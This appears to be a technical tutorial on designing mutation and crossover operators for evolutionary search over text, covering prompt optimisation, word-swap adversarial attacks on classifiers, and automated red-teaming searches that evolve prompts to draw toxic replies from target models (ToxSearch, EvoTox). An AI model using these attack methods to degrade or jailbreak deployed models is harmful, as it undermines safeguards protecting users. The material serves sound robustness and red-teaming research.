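# Designing mutation and crossover operators for evolutionary search over natural language

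## What does it mean to evolve a piece of text?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method loosely based on natural selection. It keeps a set of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the better ones, tests the copies and discards the worst. Engineers have used such algorithms since the 1960s on problems where they can measure how good an answer is but have no formula for finding a better one. The candidates are often strings of bits, lists of numbers or small programs, but they can also be sentences. A search over sentences may look for a prompt (the text given to a language model) that makes the model do better at a task, or for an input on which a model fails.

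The altering step of evolutionary search is much harder with text. Flipping a bit in a bit string produces another valid string, but changing a random word in a sentence usually makes the sentence worse, and often the result is no longer a sentence.

### The loop

*Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the loop in four steps: draw parents from the current population, produce offspring from them, score the offspring, and select the next population. The population is the set of texts the search currently holds. Parents are the texts used to produce new ones, which are called offspring. A text's score is its fitness, and one pass through the loop is a generation. The texts in the first population are the seeds, and a later text's lineage is the chain of parents and offspring that connects it to a seed.

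A variation operator is a procedure that produces offspring from parents. It is called mutation when there is one parent and crossover when there are two or more. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Language Model Crossover*.

Up to three models can take part. The target model is the one whose behaviour the search tests or improves. The generator model, if there is one, rewrites and combines the texts. The judge scores the target model's output, and may be a classifier, another language model or a person. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) keeps all three separate. In other systems, one model fills two roles, or a few lines of code replace the judge because the right answers are already known.

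### One generation by hand

Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The target model receives a short instruction followed by a review, so each instruction is a template, a reusable text with a slot for the review. An instruction's fitness is the share of twenty labelled reviews that the target model sorts correctly when given that instruction. The search starts from four seed instructions, A to D, and makes four offspring, E to H. All the scores are invented.

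| | Text | Origin | Invented fitness | Survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is this review positive or negative? | seed | 0.70 | yes |
| B | Read the film review and decide whether the writer liked the film. | seed | 0.80 | yes |
| C | Label the sentiment. | seed | 0.60 | no |
| D | Tell me about this review. | seed | 0.40 | no |
| E | Read the film review and decide whether the writer would recommend the film. | mutation of B | 0.75 | yes |
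| F | Read the film review and decide whether it is positive or negative. | crossover of A and B | 0.90 | yes |
| G | Is this review good or bad? | mutation of A | 0.55 | no |
| H | (a chatty remark about films, with no instruction in it) | crossover of B and C | 0 | no |

The rules for choosing parents and survivors come from *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early system for evolving prompts. On each draw, a text's chance of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The seeds' scores add up to 2.5, so the chances are 0.28 for A, 0.32 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.16 for D. Two mutations and two crossovers need six draws. In this example D is not drawn at all, which would happen about one time in three.

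The operators then produce the offspring. F joins the opening of B to the clear question in A and scores higher than both. G differs from A by two words, but a "good" review can also mean a well-written one, so the question has changed and the score drops. H is invalid because the generator model did not follow its instructions and its output is useless as a prompt. A refusal or a broken format would also be invalid. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives such outputs a fitness of zero, as does the table.

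For replacement, Guo and colleagues pool the old texts with the new ones and keep the best, so the population stays the same size. That leaves F, B, E and A. Mean fitness has risen from 0.625 to about 0.79, and the best score from 0.80 to 0.90. Some of this could be luck, since the scores of B and E differ by only one review.

Testing the three valid offspring took 60 calls to the target model, on top of 80 for the seeds. Testing normally uses most of a search's resources, so a search has an evaluation budget, the number of offspring it may test on the target model. Some systems instead count each evaluation on a single task. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes the budget of GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, in this unit. Each offspring above uses 20 such evaluations.

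*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses a different replacement rule. It tracks each prompt's score on every example separately and draws parents from the prompts that do best on at least one example. So C could still become a parent, despite its low average, if it were the only prompt to get a particular sarcastic review right.

### Three uses and their fitness

These operators grew up in three lines of work that put quite different things in the fitness slot.

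The earliest is the search for adversarial examples, texts that a person reads much as before but a classifier now labels wrongly. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) took film reviews that a classifier had labelled correctly and swapped words for near-synonyms. Fitness was the probability the classifier assigned to the wrong label, and the search stopped as soon as the label flipped. With a population of 60 texts and at most 20 generations, it succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses the gap between the classifier's scores for the two labels as fitness and minimises it. Almost every swap changes either measure slightly, so the search can track progress long before the label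 changes.

Neither fitness function measures whether the meaning is preserved, so a search could score perfectly by turning a hostile review into a friendly one, without exposing any error in the classifier. The 2018 work relies on the operator to preserve meaning by offering only replacements that are close to the old word and fit the context. Alzantot and colleagues then checked the results with 20 volunteers, whose labels for the altered reviews matched the original sentiment in 92.3% of responses.

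In prompt optimisation, fitness is performance on a set of examples, such as accuracy for classification or overlap with a reference text for summarising. There is no original to stay close to, so the wording can change freely as long as the score rises. Agrawal and colleagues evolved a single sentence asking for a search query into a page of instructions with worked examples and warnings. An evolved prompt can fit the examples and little else, so Guo and colleagues choose prompts on one set of examples and report results on another.

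Red teaming means testing a model by looking for inputs that make it misbehave. It has no answer key, so fitness depends on a judge. Shelar and Desell send each prompt to the target model and use the toxicity of the reply as the prompt's fitness, as rated from 0 to 1 by Google's Perspective service. They test each prompt only once, although the target model's replies vary between runs, so a prompt can enter the population because of one unusual reply. A high score can also result from a mistake by the judge, and the search favors those prompts as much as ones that do produce toxic replies.

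### Why operators for bit strings fail on sentences

Suppose two parents are the eight-bit strings 10110010 and 01001101. A standard crossover cuts both after the fourth bit and joins the front of the first to the back of the second, giving 10111101. A standard mutation flips a bit or two. Either way, the result is still a string of eight bits, and each bit controls the same feature of the solution as it did in the parents. Vectors of numbers are just as convenient, because adding a little random noise to each entry changes the solution only a little on most problems.

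Sentences have different lengths, and the fourth word of one has no particular relation to the fourth word of another. Cut seeds A and B after the third word and swap the ends:

- Is this review review and decide whether the writer liked the film.
- Read the film positive or negative?

Fixed positions do work in one setting, where every candidate is a set of word replacements in the same original text. Singh and colleagues store each candidate as a list of these replacements, in the form "at position 2, put this word". For example, one candidate turns "green grapes are very tasty" into "green apples are highly tasty". All candidates keep the original's length and order, so position 2 refers to the same place in each, and crossover can take each replacement from either parent with equal probability. This suits adversarial examples, which must stay close to an original. However, it cannot add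 a clause or reorder a sentence, and two prompts by different writers have no common original.

Meaningful text is also rare. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* that each letter of printed English carries about 1 bit of information, while an alphabet of 26 letters and a space could carry almost 4.8. By that estimate, a string of 40 characters has about 2^190 possible forms, of which something like 2^40, or roughly one in 10^45, are plausible English. The figure is crude for so short a string. A search also starts from readable seeds, and a sentence can survive one wrong letter. But nearly every random step makes a text less readable, and after enough steps only selection can keep the lineage readable, and each failure uses up an evaluation.

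A small change to a text can have a large effect. Deleting "not" from "the film was not dull" reverses the verdict. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, note that computer code has the same problem. A slight change to a neural network's weights tends to shift its behaviour slightly, whereas changing one symbol in a program can alter its behaviour completely. They also tested how well random edits work when several changes must fit together, by planting up to five bugs in a short function and asking for a repair in a single mutation. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with five bugs it produced no repair in 100,000 trials. A language model trained on edits by human programmers could fix all five at once. Sentences also need coordinated edits, though to a lesser degree, since changing a subject may require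 changing the verb form and a pronoun two lines later.

Guo and colleagues argue that the classical operators fail because they alter tokens (words or pieces of words) independently, while coherence depends on the connections between them. This is why a language model is used to make the changes. But fluent offspring do not make the search smooth. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) reports that a prompt which performs well can fail dramatically after a slight paraphrase. Similarity in wording, similarity in meaning and similarity in fitness are separate properties, so an operator that controls one does not necessarily control the others.

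### The operator as a distribution over offspring

The tutorial *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) describes both swapping a word from a list and asking a model for a rewrite as a proposal distribution, written q(x' | r). This is the probability that the operator produces the offspring x' when it receives the input r.

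For bit flips, r is just the parent x, and the formula is short. If each of n bits flips with probability p, then an offspring that differs from the parent in d places has probability

q(x' | x) = p^d (1 − p)^(n − d).

With eight bits and p = 1/8, the operator returns an exact copy of the parent about 34% of the time. When the operator is a language model, r is the model's entire input, which includes the instruction and the parents and may also include their scores, earlier failures or a written criticism. Mutation and crossover then differ only in how many parents r contains. We can sample from q for such an operator, even though we can't write it down.

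The tutorial uses q for the whole module that turns r into a usable offspring, including the generator model, its sampling settings, the code that reads and checks the output, and any attempts at repair. Tightening the format check therefore changes the operator, even if the instruction stays the same. Rewording the instruction also changes it, because language models react to phrasing and order even when the meaning is unchanged.

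We can measure an operator by drawing samples from q. Validity, the easiest property to measure, is the share of outputs that the search can use (three of four in the film example). Chacón Sartori and colleagues also count the repair attempts per usable offspring. In their worked example, the model must propose a round trip through five cities. Its first answer visits one city twice and omits another. The checker's error message goes into a second call, which returns a valid answer, so one usable offspring takes two calls. They read a high rate of failures and repairs as a sign that r steers the generator model badly. Checks on sentences are looser, because code can easily confirm that an output is one line long, but it is harder to confirm that the output is still an instruction to sort reviews.

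Step size is the distance in meaning between parent and offspring. Researchers usually measure it with text embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zhang and colleagues measure step size for prompts this way. Small steps can add up to a large distance from the seed, and this accumulated change in meaning along a lineage is called semantic drift.

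Diversity concerns how much the offspring differ from one another. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) isolated it in *Mutation Without Variation* by turning off selection. A language model mutated a program, then mutated the result, and so on for 300 steps, with every valid offspring accepted. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A classical random mutation did not show comparable repetition. The programs came from a small artificial language, so the figures do not carry over to English prose, though the same method can be used there. An operator can have near-perfect validity and still keep returning to the same structures. Coverage, the share of a defined range of texts or behaviours that a search has reached, depends on the seeds and the selection rule as well as on the operator.

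The chance of improvement is the share of valid offspring that score strictly higher than their parents. In the film example it is one in three, because only F does. Zhang and colleagues call it the local refinement rate and computed it for 15 language models on 8 tasks, two of them prompt optimisation. It predicted the final result of a search even after they controlled for how well each model solved the task in a single attempt, so being good at a task is at least partly separate from being good at improving other solutions to it. Measuring this rate uses up evaluation budget, unlike measuring step size or validity. The rate also depends heavily on the parent. Almost any sensible rewrite would beat D, which scores 0.40, but very few would beat F, which scores 0.90, so comparing two operators means little unless both start from the same parents.

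## How do operators that change single words or characters work?

The simplest operators for text change one word or a few letters and leave the rest of the parent as it was. They need little more than a word list or a keyboard map, so researchers could use them on classifiers years before language models could rewrite a prompt. An invented sentence from a film review will serve as the parent:

> The film was slow but the ending was very moving.

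### Replacing a word

Synonym replacement usually takes four steps:

1. Tag each word with its part of speech. Here "film" and "ending" are nouns, while "slow" and "moving" are adjectives. The tags matter because "film" and "moving" can also be verb forms, which have other synonyms.
2. Choose a position at random. Most systems skip function words such as "the", "was", "but" and "very", which leaves four positions.
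3. List candidates for the chosen word. WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, offers "tedious" and "dense" for "slow", among others.
4. Remove the candidates that do not fit the context. "Dense" belongs to the sense of "slow" that means stupid, so a good filter rejects it.

Suppose each of the four words has eight usable substitutes, and the operator chooses the position and the substitute uniformly. Each offspring then has probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. We can write out q(x' | x) in full for this operator, as we could for bit flips.

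Antonym replacement works the same way but uses a list of opposites, so "slow" might become "fast". This would be useless for adversarial examples, where the correct label must stay the same, but a red-teaming search has no label to preserve and can use it freely.

An operator that swaps words for dictionary synonyms can change fewer words than its set rate suggests. *SLAM* (2026), which presents a way to watermark text written by language models, tests the watermark by giving each word a 30% chance of being swapped for a WordNet synonym. Words with no synonym in WordNet stay as they are, so the share of words swapped is well below 30%.

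A masked language model, such as the well-known BERT, avoids this problem. It is trained to predict hidden words. If "slow" is hidden in the example, the model might propose "long", "short" or "good". It always has candidates, and they usually fit the grammar. But it uses only the surrounding words, so it can propose a word like "good", which fits the gap as well as "slow" but means something different. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, therefore looks for synonyms among word vectors (embeddings of single words) first and uses a masked model only for words that have no vector. In the SLAM tests, masked substitution also lowered the quality of the text more than dictionary synonyms did.

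Singh and colleagues use context with less computation. They hide the word they want to replace, estimate a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and take the words whose vectors lie closest. This method and the two they compared it with handle names poorly. For example, "Melbourne" became other Australian cities, because people write about cities in similar ways. Such a change keeps a news report fluent but makes it false.

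### Negation, insertion, deletion and typing errors

Negation adds a "not" or otherwise reverses a key term. Adding "not" before "slow" in "The film was slow but the ending was very moving" keeps the sentence grammatical but removes the contrast that "but" marked. A careful negation operator would also have to change the conjunction.

Insertion and deletion change the length of the text. One operator in the SLAM tests drops each word with probability 0.3, so the example sentence would lose three of its ten words on average and stay unchanged only about 3% of the time (0.7^10). A masked model can insert a word by filling a gap placed between two others. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier attack, CLARE, that uses a masked model to replace words, insert them and merge neighbouring ones. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines synonyms, deletions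 and swaps of neighbouring words, and keeps a synonym only if it lowers the confidence that a language model states in its answer.

Typing-error operators change individual letters. The classic edits are insertion ("movving"), deletion ("endng"), substitution ("skow") and transposition ("flim"). People can still read most of these misspellings, but a language model receives text as tokens, and one wrong letter can split a familiar token into several unfamiliar pieces. Some errors also produce real words, such as "low" when "slow" loses its first letter, and a reader may not notice the mistake.

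*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) specifies an operator that draws the number of errors from a binomial distribution, picks that many tokens at random, and in each one either doubles a letter or replaces it with a neighbour on the keyboard. If each word of the example is one token and the error rate is 0.1, the operator makes one error on average and none about 35% of the time. It applies errors only to the question and leaves the instructions about answer format unchanged. Otherwise, it could be unclear whether a model had misread the question or the format instructions.

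Keyboards and typing errors differ between languages. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduced MulTypo, a tool that imitates typing on the keyboards of particular languages. In tests on 18 open models, both small and large models did noticeably worse on text with errors. Changing the keyboard map is not enough for Japanese, because people type it by sound and software converts the sounds into characters, so a slip can produce a wrong but correctly written word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) adds errors of this sort, which letter edits designed for English do not produce.

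The error rate needs a limit. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses MulTypo at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and warns that the higher rates may destroy information the task depends on. If a typo removes a digit from a sum, a wrong answer doesn't measure the model's robustness.

### The genetic attack of 2018

Alzantot and colleagues built the first widely copied evolutionary search from such word swaps. Their mutation operator picks a word and finds its eight nearest neighbours among word vectors, ignoring any more than 0.5 away. It uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms together and antonyms apart, a method called counter-fitting. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because words like "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts and so have similar vectors. The operator then uses a language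 model to rank the candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keeps the best four.

The operator then tries these four on the target model and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. Mutation therefore includes some selection, and one offspring can require four evaluations. The operator is also more likely to pick words with many close neighbours, so the search spends more of its time on words with more possible replacements.

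Crossover picks each word at random from one parent or the other, as in the system of Singh and colleagues. Suppose one parent reads "The movie was slow but the ending was very touching" and the other reads "The film was sluggish but the ending was very moving". They differ in three positions, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible offspring, including copies of both parents. Every offspring then goes through mutation, and the best text of each generation passes unchanged to the next.

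The attack reached the 97% success rate already mentioned against a classifier of film reviews. In one hostile review, it changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" and "kids" to "youngsters", and the classifier then rated the review as favourable. Against a second model, which classified whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded on 70% of examples and changed 23% of the words on average. These sentences had only about nine words, and the attack could change at most a quarter of the words, so it could swap only two in a typical sentence.

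As a baseline, Alzantot and colleagues applied the mutation operator repeatedly to a single text, with no population and no crossover. This succeeded on 52% of the film reviews and changed 19% of the words, compared with 14.7% for the full algorithm.

The 20 volunteers who checked the sentiment of the altered reviews also compared them with the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call the average difference of 2.23 small, but it is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5, so the volunteers evidently noticed the edits even though they still agreed with the original label.

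### Where the substitutes come from

A search can only use the substitutes its operator offers. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word may replace another if they have the same part of speech and a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other.

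On three datasets, HowNet supplied 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, while WordNet and the filtered word vectors of the 2018 attack each supplied between 3 and 4. For "pie", WordNet had none, and the word vectors gave six, including "tart" but also "shoemaker". HowNet gave more than sixty, among them "cake", "cheese" and "popcorn". These words share sememes with "pie" mainly because they are all foods, so HowNet's substitutes are often words of the same category rather than synonyms. Swapping one food for another does no harm when the task is to judge whether a reviewer liked a film, but it would make a recipe wrong.

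The longer lists led to more successful attacks. With the same greedy search against a BERT classifier on short film reviews, the success rate was 56.2% with the word vectors, 64.6% with WordNet and 74.8% with HowNet. Loosening the limits on the word vectors also lengthens their lists. In the genetic attack on the same classifier, this raised the success rate from 66.2% to 83.5%, but human raters still gave the original label to 56.5% of the successful examples, down from 74.5%.

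### Counting what swaps can reach

If each of W words in a text has T substitutes, the text has (T + 1)^W versions, including the original, because each word can also stay unchanged. The example sentence has four changeable words, so with eight substitutes for each, it has 9^4 = 6,561 versions.

| Words changed | Ways to choose them | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 × 8² = 384 |
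| 3 | 4 | 4 × 8³ = 2,048 |
| 4 | 1 | 8⁴ = 4,096 |

More than 60% of the versions change all four words. If the search may change at most a quarter of a text, as in the sentence-pair task of 2018, only one or two of the ten words can change. A program could test all 416 remaining altered texts and still test fewer than a full genetic search, which produces about 1,200 offspring in 20 generations with a population of 60. Evolutionary search is more useful on longer texts. A review with 40 changeable words has 9^40 versions, or about 10^38.

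The number of versions also depends on how many substitutes each word has. With three per word, roughly what WordNet offered, the example has 4^4 = 256 versions. With twelve, roughly what HowNet offered, it has 13^4 = 28,561.

These counts assume that the operator always chooses replacements from the list for the original word at each position. If it looks up the current word instead, successive mutations can move from "slow" to "dull" to "blunt". This lets the search reach more texts but increases the risk that the meaning drifts.

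Swaps cannot reorder the sentence into "The ending was very moving but the film was slow", however long the lists are, because one of them would have to replace "but" with "moving". They also can't turn the sentence into advice to a friend or put a question before it. In a prompt, they can replace "decide" with "determine", but they can't add a worked example or an instruction for the model to check its answer.

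In principle, operators that insert, delete and reorder words remove this limit, because a long enough sequence of edits can turn any text into any other. But reaching the reordered sentence above by swapping neighbouring words would take at least 21 steps, and selection would discard most of the garbled intermediate texts unless the fitness function happened to reward them.

### Does the search algorithm matter?

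Attacks that followed the 2018 attack often introduced a new search algorithm together with a new source of substitutes, which made it hard to tell which of the two had helped. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) separated these parts in a software library that builds each attack from a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method. The transformation and the constraints make up most of what this report calls the operator. Of the 16 published attacks rebuilt in the library, six take their substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, as the 2018 attack did. Storing earlier results made the genetic algorithm five times faster, so it must have been testing the same texts repeatedly.

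*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) used this library to compare search algorithms while holding the allowed substitutions fixed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against a BERT classifier of film reviews.

| Search method | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
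| Beam search (width 8) | 21.8% | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% | 80.0% | 65.6% |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 82.4% | 65.4% |

Greedy search tries every allowed swap, keeps the best result, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the best eight. Zang and colleagues' particle swarm method moves each text towards the best version found so far. With any one source of substitutes, the last three methods differ by at most 2.4 percentage points. Changing the source raises the genetic algorithm's score from 21.8% to 80.0%. Part of that gap comes from the filters, which also differed between the sources and were strictest for the word vectors.

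Yoo and colleagues conclude that the choice of search algorithm has a "modest impact" on success, although going through the words in random order did much worse with HowNet substitutions. The genetic algorithm beat beam search in only 1 of 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitutions, and it needed more calls to the target model in 11. The population-based search from 2018 did far better than a baseline that chose its words at random, but a simple search that tries every position gets most of the same benefit.

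The same caution applies to newer attacks. A genetic attack by Singh and colleagues cut one film-review classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an earlier attack that uses a masked language model, cut it to 27.6%. But the genetic attack changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE, and lacked BAE's requirement that the altered sentence stay close in meaning to the original. Some of its advantage may therefore come from looser rules rather than from the genetic algorithm.

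People can also do this search. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers swapped words while watching a classifier's response. Their examples were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, but the crowdworkers found them with far less computation.

### Word and character edits in 2025 and 2026

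Much current work applies these operators at a fixed rate, without evolution. Synonym swaps are a standard test for watermarks and for detectors of machine-written text, because the experimenter can set exactly how many words change. In *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), the detector loses accuracy gradually as the share of swapped words rises, and more sharply when a paraphraser rewrites whole sentences.

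Single words can also matter in prompt optimisation. In *Genetic Auto-prompt Learning for Pre-trained Code Intelligence Language Models*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2024) evolve short prompts for models that analyse program code. Changing one word that stood for an answer label lowered defect-detection performance by 6.66%. Their prompts can vary in length because the best length isn't known in advance.

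Attacks on language models now often use word swaps as one of several operators. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) still follows the older pattern of tagging words, masking some, ranking candidates with BERT and checking similarity. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) picks one of seven operators at random for each mutation. Some change words, and others change the sentence structure or the context. A separate model checks the result's grammar, because free mutation can introduce errors or alter the intent of the request.

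ToxSearch uses a language model for part of the older procedure. Code still tags the words and chooses one at random, but the generator model proposes the replacement, which used to require a dictionary and a context filter. For masked substitution, Shelar and Desell give the generator the original word as well as the gap, whereas BERT would not receive the original word. For typing errors, they name one or more of eight types, such as missing letters or misspellings by sound, and leave the placement to the generator. The word-level replacements produced good results for the number of evaluations they used.

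The generator can refuse or add a comment, which a dictionary cannot do, and it may ignore the limits of the operator. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, keep the same operators and print a stored example for most of them. In a question about measles, the synonym operator replaced "vaccinated" with "pollute", which is neither a synonym nor the right verb form. The typing-error operator received a question about restrictions on Instagram and returned a different, shorter question with misspellings. A single example per operator can't show how common such failures are, and the generator was a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. Still, an operator that is supposed to change a few letters may rewrite the whole sentence. The length of a word list then no longer determines what the operator can produce,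 and its step size has to be measured on actual offspring.

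## How does a language model serve as a mutation operator?

A search can change a whole sentence at once by sending the parent to a language model with an instruction such as "say this in another way" and using the reply as the offspring. The offspring can have any length and structure, but the designer can't guarantee that the model will make the requested change.

### From instruction to offspring

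The prompt template of Chacón Sartori and colleagues contains the parent, the instruction to change it, a description of the task, and the required output format. The language model keeps no memory between calls, so the prompt must also include anything from earlier attempts that should affect the next one.

The generator samples its reply one token at a time, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely token. At a low temperature, repeated calls return almost the same rewrite. Raising the temperature gives more variety, but also more replies that don't follow the required format.

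Code then has to extract the offspring from the reply, because generators often add a greeting or an explanation. Next, it checks the text, starting with the tests that need the least compute. For an evolved prompt, it might check that the text isn't empty, differs from the parent and stays under a length limit. If a check fails, the operator can send the reply back to the generator with an error message.

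Chacón Sartori and colleagues cap these repairs at K per offspring, so each offspring takes up to K + 1 calls. If each reply is valid with probability v, independently of the others, all K + 1 calls fail with probability (1 − v)^(K + 1). With v = 0.75 and K = 3, that is about 0.4%, and an offspring takes 1.33 calls on average. Real failures are not fully independent, since a generator that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again.

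The film example gives a bad reply a fitness of zero, but there are other ways to handle one. Gurkan and colleagues send the error message back up to five times, then try a second model up to five times, which was always enough in their experiments. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (2024) describes a mutation operator that returns the parent unchanged if the reply has the wrong format. This lets the search continue, but it may test the same text twice, and a count of invalid offspring no longer includes the failure.

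### Five rewrites of one sentence

Seed B from the film-review example can serve as the parent:

> Read the film review and decide whether the writer liked the film.

These are possible offspring, written for illustration:

| Operator | Offspring |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Go through the film review and judge whether its author enjoyed the film. |
| Back-translation | Read the film critique and decide whether the author liked the film. |
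| Change of style | Have a look at this film review. Was the writer a fan? |
| Expansion | Read the film review, note what the writer praises and what the writer criticises, and decide whether the writer liked the film overall. |
| Shortening | Did the writer like the film? |

A paraphrase should keep the meaning and change the wording, and the instruction can also set how much the wording must change. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), a prompt optimiser discussed below, includes instructions that forbid the generator to reuse any word of the original. Applied strictly to the film sentence, such an instruction would rule out "film", "review" and even "the".

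Back-translation translates the text into another language and back, so each offspring takes two calls instead of one. The generator is not told what to change, so the changes come from mismatches between the two languages. German, for example, uses "Kritik" for both a review and criticism, so "review" could return as "critique". A good translator may return the sentence unchanged, but a more distant language, or a chain of several, will usually change more.

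A change of style keeps the request but alters the tone or the imagined audience. Promptbreeder starts with more than fifty instructions, many of this kind, such as explaining the task to a child or putting it in verse. Style and meaning are hard to separate completely. For example, "Was the writer a fan?" could refer to the film, its director or the series it belongs to.

Expansion adds content the parent lacked. The offspring in the table includes a new step, weighing praise against criticism. The generator takes this content from its training, so it may add bad advice as easily as good. Fernando and colleagues evolved a pair of long prompts for detecting hate speech, with definitions, criteria and a warning about satire. The pair scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line prompt written by hand.

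Shortening a prompt may remove something the task needs. "Did the writer like the film?" no longer mentions a review, and the target model might reply "yes" where the scoring code expects "favourable". But extra words don't always help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best prompt that Fernando and colleagues evolved without worked examples was little more than the word "SOLUTION" and scored 83.9%. *PhaseEvo* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also reports prompts that became shorter and better during the search.

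### Rewriting with earlier scores in view

None of these five operators uses the parent's score. The generator's prompt can include it by listing earlier instructions with their scores, such as "Label the sentiment" at 0.60, "Is this review positive or negative?" at 0.70 and the parent at 0.80. The generator might then propose "Read the film review and decide whether the writer's view of the film is positive or negative", which combines features of the two highest-scoring instructions.

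EvoTox, a red-teaming tool presented in *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025), can be used to test whether such information helps. It holds one prompt at a time. In each generation, the generator rewrites the prompt five times, each time with a request aimed at a different category of toxic speech. The target model answers all five versions, and Google's Perspective service scores the answers. The best offspring replaces the parent if it scores at least as high. A search lasts ten generations, or 50 tests. Corbo and colleagues ran 100 searches for each of 11 pairings of target and generator.

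The experiment compared four versions of the operator. The plain version shows the generator a few examples of rewriting and then the parent. The second adds the parent's score. The third also halves any score above 0.35, to push the search away from prompts where it tends to get stuck. The last adds a history of the five previous rounds.

Showing the score did not significantly change the results compared with the plain version in any of the 11 pairings. Adding the history made them significantly worse in ten. Corbo and colleagues suggest that the longer input overwhelmed the generator. The exception fits this explanation, as it was the only pairing in which DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, did the rewriting. The other generators had between 7 and 13 billion. One pairing is not enough to show that large models can use the history, but the result from the small models may not apply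 to current generators.

The two versions with scores but no history reached the highest single toxicity score in 36% and 54% of cases, compared with 9% for the plain version. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of typical runs, because a maximum depends on one run in a hundred.

All versions of EvoTox scored far above the baselines, which included questions drawn at random from the seed collection, two sets of harmful requests, hand-written attack templates and AutoDAN, an evolutionary attack that relies on light edits such as synonym replacement. In more than 90% of comparisons between one EvoTox run and one baseline run, the EvoTox run had the higher toxicity score. But no baseline had the same generator rewrite the seeds without selection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of evolution from the effect of asking a language model for more provocative questions, although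 average toxicity rose over the generations.

Corbo and colleagues also asked 81 people to compare the fluency of prompts from different methods. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values favour EvoTox, EvoTox averaged −0.14 against the unaltered seed questions, 0.50 against the attack templates and 0.13 against AutoDAN. Its rewrites were a little less fluent than the seed questions but stayed close to human writing. The advantage over AutoDAN was small, and the raters agreed only slightly on that comparison. The researchers had recruited the raters from their own contacts.

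Calling the generator added 22% to 35% to the running time, depending on the target model. The target model typically took about 10 seconds to answer, while AutoDAN's light edits took around a ten-thousandth of a second. Rewriting with a language model is much slower than swapping words, but most of the search's running time is still spent on the target model's answers.

### Mutating the instructions for mutation

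The designer of EvoTox has to choose the rewriting requests in advance. Promptbreeder evolves them along with the prompts. Each member of its population contains two task prompts, which the target model uses one after the other, and a mutation instruction for changing them. If P is a task prompt and M a mutation instruction, the basic operator is

P' = LLM(M + P),

where the plus sign joins the two texts. The same model can also rewrite M, using a fixed instruction H:

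M' = LLM(H + M).

Suppose the mutation instruction M is "explain the instruction as a good teacher would". The new mutation instruction M' might be "explain the instruction simply and give one example". The system immediately applies M' to the task prompt, so the offspring's score also measures how well M' works. If the offspring does well, it and M' survive together.

Promptbreeder draws two members of a population of 50, overwrites the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one, and repeats this for 20 to 30 generations. For each mutation it picks one of nine operators at random, with equal probability. Fernando and colleagues sort them into five classes:

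- Direct mutation rewrites a task prompt with its mutation instruction, or writes a new one from the problem description without any parent.
- Distribution-based mutation gives the generator a list of prompts to continue. The list may contain the current population, ranked or unranked, or the successive best prompts in one lineage. An operator that reads several members of the population counts as crossover under the definition used here.
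- Hypermutation changes the mutation instruction, either by rewriting the old one or by making a new one from the problem description and a "thinking style", such as breaking a problem into parts.
- Lamarckian mutation gives the generator correct solutions and asks what instruction could have led to them. It takes its name from Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits acquired during life.
- The last class replaces a task prompt with one from another member, or changes the worked examples that accompany the prompts.

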